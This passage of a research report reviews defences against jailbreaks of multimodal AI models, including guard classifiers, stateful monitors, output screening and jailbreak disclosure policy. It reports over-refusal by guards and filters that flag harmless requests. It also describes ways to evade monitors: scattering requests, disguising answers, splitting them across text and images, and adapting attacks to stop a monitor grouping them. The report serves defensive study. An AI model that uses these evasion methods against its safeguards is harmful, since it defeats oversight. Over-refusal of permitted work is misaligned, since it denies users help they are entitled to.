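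LLaVAShield, a guard designed for long conversations, had the highest F1 score on VLSBench, at 0.994, but it flagged two-thirds of the harmless images in SingGuard-Bench. Many of those images are deliberately sensitive, such as medical or artistic ones, so all four guards should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary photos.

Writing out its full reasoning raises SingGuard's average F1 score on the multimodal sets only from 0.902 to 0.910, but increases the time to reach a verdict from 0.43 to 7.28 seconds. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends GuardReasoner's reasoning approach to video and audio, with 181,000 training samples.

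### Harmless examples for guards

Guards, like the main model, need harmless training examples to reduce false alarms. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) trained a small multimodal guard for Nvidia on human-labelled and generated data, including harmless documents, charts and diagrams. The guard wrongly flagged an average of 3.0% of examples across three sets of harmless exam questions, documents and diagrams, compared with 2.6% for Llama Guard 4. Documents caused most of the false alarms despite the extra training data, perhaps because forms and scanned pages can look like private information.

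Almost all the images in the human-labelled part are real photographs or text on a plain background. Singh and colleagues avoided generated pictures because those in older sets were often blurry and less detailed than the pictures users upload. Their reasoning is plausible, but they don't compare the guard with one trained on generated pictures.

Using AI for part of the work didn't always save time. In one arrangement, a language model wrote requests and image descriptions, and people searched for real photos to match. This was 25% to 30% slower than giving people photos and having them write the requests, because suitable photos were hard to find.

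### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) are the best-documented guards trained on synthetic data. The method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The team considers the permitted list essential for limiting over-refusal.

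A language model without safety training writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes accidental refusals. Other programs translate and reword the results and apply known jailbreak techniques, and an automated attacker writes new attacks. The team also adds harmless text from outside contractors. It then trains one classifier to check requests and another to check the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

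To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. The company offered up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

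The prototype also refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreaks held out from its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals in real use by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But Anthropic tested this version with automated attacks, so the paper's strongest test was not run on the version with the acceptable refusal rate.

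More testing exposed weaknesses in the design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter a request through harmless text, and others that make the model disguise its answer. The classifier for answers couldn't recognise some disguises because it checked answers without the request. Such attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another.

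The team therefore built a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. To save compute, they later added a first check that sends only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. In the final system, this check is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Serious attacks per 100,000 attempts | Classifier cost | Refusals in real use |
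|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

An attack counts as serious if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The compute figures are relative to the earlier classifiers, not to the main model.

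The savings are clear, and a refusal rate of one in 2,000 requests is low. The improvement in robustness is less certain because testers found so few serious attacks. If the final system were no better than the earlier design, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious attacks on average and, assuming attempts are independent, one or none about 12% of the time. The questions, rewards and protected models also changed between some tests.

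No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the reward programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find some for the version with two classifiers in sequence.

Both papers describe attacks in text, and the human tests cover only a few kinds of weapons. The papers show that synthetic data can train a strong guard against a narrow set of dangers, but they don't show that the guard would recognise harmful images.

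### Retraining after a new attack

Generated data can also help a team respond quickly to a new attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write many variants of each new text jailbreak and used them to adapt the defence. The best of their five methods fine-tuned a classifier that checks requests. With one example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate more than 240-fold on similar attacks and more than 15-fold on less similar ones. For an attack that worked 48% of the time, that would mean success rates below 0.2% and 3.2%. Better generators and more variants both improved the defence.

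Such a response requires someone to notice the attack first, and the study covered only text. For images, the generator would have to vary the pictures as well, or the guard might learn to recognise only one layout.

Developers can similarly adapt Constitutional Classifiers to a new kind of danger by adding a category to the constitution, generating examples and retraining the classifiers. Giving a guard model a new written rule without retraining is faster but less reliable. SingGuard is designed to accept new rules while in use, but when a new rule forbade something that had been allowed, it followed the rule in only 57% of 500 cases. Qwen3-VL-8B, an ordinary open model, did so in 38%.

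Companies also update guards to reduce false alarms. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described how Claude Fable 5's filters flagged harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update made the system pass about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model.

OpenAI protects its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, with a multimodal guard that checks the text and images users submit as well as the finished picture. The company has improved this guard with further training based on feedback. Neither company said in its announcement how much of the improvement came from generated data.

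### What can go wrong

A model that has overfitted to one generator's style can still score well on a test made with that generator. Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, but OpenAI used its GPT-Red attacker in both training and this test. The multi-turn test with unfamiliar attackers is therefore better evidence of general robustness.

Image guards have the same problem when the test pictures are also generated. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes an internal test of the image guard ShieldGemma 2 on about 500 generated examples for each of three kinds of harm. In Ant Group's tests on UnsafeBench, which includes real photographs, ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 score of 0.53. The score may be low partly because UnsafeBench covers harms that ShieldGemma 2 wasn't built to detect.

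Errors by the models that label the data can also carry over to the guard. The labels from Ant Group's models matched human judgments of whether a sample was safe more than 90% of the time. If 10% of the labels for the 600,000 multimodal samples were wrong, the guard would be trained on 60,000 wrong labels. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe trained on another classifier's scores did about as well as one trained on the original labels. Training a model to copy a good classifier can therefore work, but the copy will probably repeat the classifier's mistakes.

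More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help against new attacks. The probe used about a quarter of the available training conversations, and adding more didn't improve it. GuardReasoner-VL had 46,030 text-image pairs in its training data and still missed most of the split attacks. A team whose model misses a kind of attack should generate examples of that kind, with matching harmless cases, instead of more of the data it already has.

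Attackers can also make multimodal guards flag safe inputs, which could block legitimate users. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies these attacks.

Training a guard on too narrow a mix of data can damage its other abilities. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their guard on images alone, it became worse at judging text. Adding the texts and text-image pairs avoided this. For a main model, developers should also test ordinary reasoning and image understanding before and after safety training, because a drop in harmful answers could mean only that the model has become less capable.

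### Image requests in recent system cards

Developers publish less about harmful image-text requests than about text jailbreaks. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with forbidden requests that combine text and images and measured how often it responded safely. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hateful content, but the difference was not statistically significant.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a high rate of harmless answers to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent Claude model. These summary results don't separate requests with images from text-only ones, so they can't show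 whether the models are equally safe with both.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) gives outside test results for several models under multimodal attack, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 97.24% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL fell to about 60% on VLJailbreakBench. That benchmark appeared in early 2025, so developers could have trained on its published attacks, and its fixed samples don't show how the models would respond to an attacker who adapts to them. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL, both released later, failed on about two in five of its cases.

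## Where can a data-driven attack be interrupted?

An attacker who builds jailbreaks from generated data has to produce samples, try them on a target and then use the ones that work. Defenders can intervene at each stage, but they have much less control over the first because anyone can generate samples on a private computer. If the target is a commercial model, the later stages require sending requests through its provider.

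### Generating the samples

Commercial models often refuse to write attack material, but people may only switch to another model, as Schaeffer and colleagues did when they moved from Claude to Llama 3 for the harmful answers in their 2024 transfer study.

Refusals also hinder safety research. A developer who wants fifty rewordings of the forbidden cake request to test a defence sends much the same instructions as an attacker, so the wording alone doesn't show which of them is asking.

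Providers can also detect and ban accounts that misuse a model on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several cases in which companies trained their own models on Claude's outputs without permission. These cases don't involve jailbreak data, but generating it also takes many automated requests. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, but the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool of accounts. Staff at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up on Claude Fable because of its safeguards and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. If attackers who generate jailbreak data behave the same way, one provider's safeguards will drive some of them to other providers instead of stopping them.

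Monitoring can also get ordinary users banned by mistake. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of violations. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals. The share of all bans that were mistaken is unknown, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and many of the banned accounts may have been fake.

To monitor use, the company must also keep records. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it can study jailbreaks, and acknowledges that the policy has "real costs" with customers. It can also make users verify their identity if it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale of access.

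None of these measures affects open-weight models, which anyone can download, run without a provider seeing the requests, and fine-tune until they stop refusing. Zhang and colleagues made the images in *Jailbreak Connectivity* with an open-weight model, so no provider could have noticed that stage of the attack. Refusals and bans can deny attackers the best commercial generators, but they can't prevent generation altogether.

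### Detecting repeated tests

An attacker usually has to send samples to a commercial model to find out which ones work. Anthropic describes a developer that sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each using a different method to extract its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Researchers build jailbreak datasets in the same way, by keeping the samples that succeed.

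Most guard models judge each request or conversation separately, so they can't see that someone has already tried hundreds of variations. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier requests. The one in Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each new request for suspicion.
2. An embedding model converts the request into an embedding.
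3. The system groups the request with similar ones from any account.
4. If a request looks suspicious enough, or its group has built up enough evidence, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they belong to an attack.

The team designed this monitor for cyberattacks that a group splits among many accounts. It detected them about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. Testers with full access to the system then attacked it for two months, which helped the team improve it. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack across accounts.

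However, the simulated traffic contained only 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew, and a large provider would have far more of it than the simulation did.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) built a defence from this design in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. They used 35 harmful requests to test it against two automated attacks, PAIR and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which search for jailbreaks by trial and error. The only feedback the attacks received was whether the defence had blocked each attempt. The table shows the share of harmful requests that eventually got through.

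| Attack | Ordinary classifier | Stateful monitor | Stateful monitor, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% | 97% to 100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% |

The ranges in the last column cover two ways of adapting the attacks. One stops the monitor from grouping the attempts, and the other stops it from recognising a group as harmful. The first was designed for an attacker who knows how the defender groups requests, but it still succeeded at least 89% of the time when the attacker had to guess the defender's embedding model. It also succeeded 94% of the time against a second monitor, which compared requests in several ways and had completely stopped the unadapted attack.

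Sabolić and colleagues counted a success whenever the defence let a harmful request through, so these rates are not attack success rates in this report's usual sense. They did not check whether a model then answered the request, and a well-trained model might still have refused. They also used general-purpose language models as classifiers, and classifiers trained for the task might have done better.

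The results still show why a defence needs testing against attackers who know about it. A reader who saw only the third column would think the monitor had almost solved the problem. Similarly, researchers proposed stateful detection for image classifiers in 2019 and extended it in 2022 to compare requests from all users, but an adaptive attack broke these defences in 2023.

### What detection costs other users

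In Sabolić and colleagues' tests, the monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, while the ordinary classifier blocked 0.35%. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would mean 35,000 wrongly blocked requests instead of 3,500. They think better instructions could lower the monitor's error rate.

An attacker can also deliberately make the problem worse by getting the monitor to block a subject that many harmless users ask about. In the team's test, 250 hostile requests (0.1% of the traffic) raised the block rate for harmless requests by about five percentage points, which is roughly 50 more harmless requests blocked for each hostile one.

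Both studies used text-based attacks, and requests that include pictures may be harder to group. Many innocent users attach a photo and write "What is this?", so a monitor that compared only the words would group them with an attacker who did the same. The monitor would have to compare the pictures too, and attackers can easily generate new ones.

### Limiting requests and explanations

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can send in a given time. None of the studies above tested one separately, but its main weakness is that an attacker can spread requests across many accounts. Sabolić and colleagues allowed Boundary Point Jailbreaking up to 250,000 attempts for each harmful request. At 1,000 attempts a day, one account would need 250 days to use them all. With 5,000 accounts, about as many as in the pool that Anthropic banned, each would have to send only 50 in total.

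A rate limit therefore works only if creating accounts is also difficult. The limit slows down honest testers too, since the 12,000 test cases calculated at the start of this report would take 12 days at the same rate. Providers could give known researchers higher limits, but this would favour people affiliated with an institution.

Providers can also slow an attacker's search by revealing less about why they blocked a request. With a detailed explanation or a numerical risk score, an attacker can see which changes are helping and train a stand-in model on better labels. But the attacker most needs to know whether an attempt was blocked, and hiding the reason doesn't hide that. In the tests by Sabolić and colleagues, that information alone was enough to beat the ordinary classifier for more than three-quarters of the requests.

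Secrecy also inconveniences legitimate users. If a provider blocks a parent's question about cleaning products and doesn't explain why, the parent can't tell whether the wording, the photo or the subject caused the block. One compromise is to give a general reason and a way to appeal, without revealing the score or the exact rule.

### Screening images and text together

Once an attacker has a working sample, the only defences left are those around the deployed model. A guard has to check text and images together, because separate filters can each pass their half of a forbidden request. If cake recipes were forbidden, for example, a text filter could pass "How do I make this?" and an image filter could pass the accompanying photo of a chocolate cake.

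A guard that reads both the image and the text may still fail to connect them, and GuardReasoner-VL missed most of the split attacks in Ant Group's tests. A joint guard also needs the conversation history, because a question may refer to a picture sent several messages earlier. This takes more computing power and doesn't prevent false alarms on sensitive but innocent images.

### Altering the input

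A provider can also alter an input before it reaches the model, for example by rewording the text or compressing the image. This is called input transformation, and it can disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording or tiny image details. Chen and colleagues also describe a detection method that compares the model's responses to several altered versions of the same input. Large differences suggest that the original may be an attack.

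In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang and colleagues report that their jailbreak images still worked after common image processing, so a provider shouldn't rely on such processing alone.

Altering an image can't stop attacks that depend on its meaning, because a compressed photo of a chocolate cake still shows a chocolate cake. Replacing the image with a written description protects the model only if the danger appears in the description. Legitimate users can also lose details they need, such as the small print on a medicine label. Comparing several versions of each input avoids this loss but requires running the model several times.

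### FragGuard: screening the answer in pieces

Output screening checks the model's answer before the user sees it, so it can catch a harmful answer even if the attack is new. *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Das, Jawad and colleagues, 2026) tests a multimodal example, FragGuard, against the paper's own attack, which used images and requests from MM-SafetyBench over several turns of conversation.

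FragGuard cuts an answer into short fragments, and three language models score each fragment for harm. If *T*ⱼₖ is model *j*'s score for fragment *k*, the score for the whole answer is the highest of them all:

$$T_{\text{final}}=\max_{j}\max_{k}T_{j,k}$$

If this score exceeds a fixed limit, the user gets a refusal instead of the answer. The table compares FragGuard with a simpler defence in which the models read the whole answer at once.

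| Model under attack | No screening | Whole answer | FragGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 91.50% | 4.42% | 0.96% |
| GPT-4o | 77.31% | 13.46% | 8.08% |

Most of the improvement came from screening the answer in any form. For GPT-4o, screening the whole answer lowered the attack success rate by about 64 percentage points, and splitting the answer into fragments first lowered the rate by another five. Das and colleagues suggest that fragments help because a short harmful passage is harder to detect in a long, mostly harmless answer.

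People checked 65 answers per model and found the same success rates after screening as the AI judges. This makes the main result more credible, though the sample is small.

Splitting the answer seemed to matter more in a second test, with a different set of screening models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, attack success fell from 68.09% to 35.01% with whole-answer screening and to 0.58% with FragGuard. But Mistral-7B was both a screening model and one of the two judges. It had already helped remove the fragments it flagged as harmful, so it was unlikely to rate much of what was left as harmful.

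Das and colleagues applied FragGuard to answers that the attack had already produced, so the attack could not adapt to it. An attacker who knew about FragGuard could try to obtain answers that look harmless to the screening models. This is plausible because testers of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers got models to disguise their answers. FragGuard may be especially vulnerable because it scores only the answer. It would also have trouble with a reply such as "Yes, go ahead" to a dangerous question about a picture.

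The cost to legitimate users is largely unknown. Das and colleagues tested FragGuard on a single harmless picture and question, and it left the answer unchanged. But taking the highest of many scores makes false alarms more likely. Suppose each model wrongly flags 1% of harmless fragments, and an answer has ten fragments. With three models, that makes 30 checks. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

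$$1-0.99^{30}\approx 26\%$$

Screening the whole answer would take only three checks, which gives a chance of about 3% at the same error rate. The real difference is probably smaller because the models make some of the same mistakes, but a single example isn't enough to measure it.

The choice of test set also makes it hard to see when FragGuard blocks harmless answers. A screen that blocked ordinary advice would score well on MM-SafetyBench's mild scenarios but annoy many real users. A fair test would add thousands of harmless image questions, including some on sensitive subjects, and report how many answers FragGuard wrongly blocked and how long users waited.

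### Should researchers publish attack data?

Published attack data lets other people check a study's claims. Souly and colleagues could count the bomb-making requests in AdvBench, and Golchin and Wetter could measure its near-duplicates, only because they had access to the data. It also helps defenders, who can train a guard against a new kind of attack much more easily when they have an example.

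The main argument against publishing jailbreak datasets is that it gives attackers tested samples. A set of only successful jailbreaks is especially useful to them. Both sides rely mainly on reasoning, because there seems to be a lack of direct evidence about how much misuse public datasets cause or how much restricted access prevents.

Access rules range from open publication to complete withholding. 0DIN, a programme that collects reports of AI vulnerabilities, is among the most open. It publishes an updated collection every week, according to *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026). Each entry names the vulnerability type and the affected model, and a vetted subset also includes the prompts that triggered the failures.

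Other projects ask for some information before granting access. Huang and colleagues ask people who want GuidedBench to log in, accept conditions and briefly explain how they plan to use it. Applicants for JailbreakQR must give an institutional email address or an ORCID (a researcher identifier) and accept a data use agreement. Anyone can register for an ORCID, so a determined attacker could meet this requirement. The rules may still deter casual misuse and leave a record of who asked for the data, but they can't stop an approved user from sharing a copy.

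Sabolić and colleagues took a strict approach, publishing their methods and results but not the attack texts. Readers can learn which weaknesses to look for but can't repeat the experiment exactly.

Researchers could publish a dataset's plain requests, along with the category labels and success records suggested earlier. They could share the working jailbreaks only with affected developers and approved researchers, at least until the developers have fixed the problem.

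### Rules for testing and reporting

Researchers who want to report a jailbreak to a developer first have to find it without breaking the developer's rules. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, warned in a 2025 policy brief that leading companies' terms of service prohibited outside safety research. Researchers therefore risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. Bans meant for attackers can also deter people who would report weaknesses.

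HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, introduced a framework in January 2026 that partially solves this problem (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to sue over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). The framework is voluntary, so it protects researchers only when they test the products of companies that have joined.

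Reporting a jailbreak can also be difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work on jailbreak research, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks in August 2026. Both companies ran reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants had to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed.

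Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful requests and received only an automatic reply.

Anthropic has a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers and publish the finding once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for these reports. It has also published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, because developers and governments had no common scale.

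Confidentiality gives a developer time to fix a problem before attackers learn of it. But if confidentiality never ends, other developers may not find out that the same jailbreak works on their models, and the public can't judge how often safeguards fail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers immediately.

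A longer-term proposal is for an independent organisation to receive reports of AI vulnerabilities, rate them consistently and pass them to every affected developer. It could also host shared datasets for training classifiers, so that one company's report would improve several companies' defences. The organisation would be modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities to CERT/CC, but developers can still choose whether to respond.
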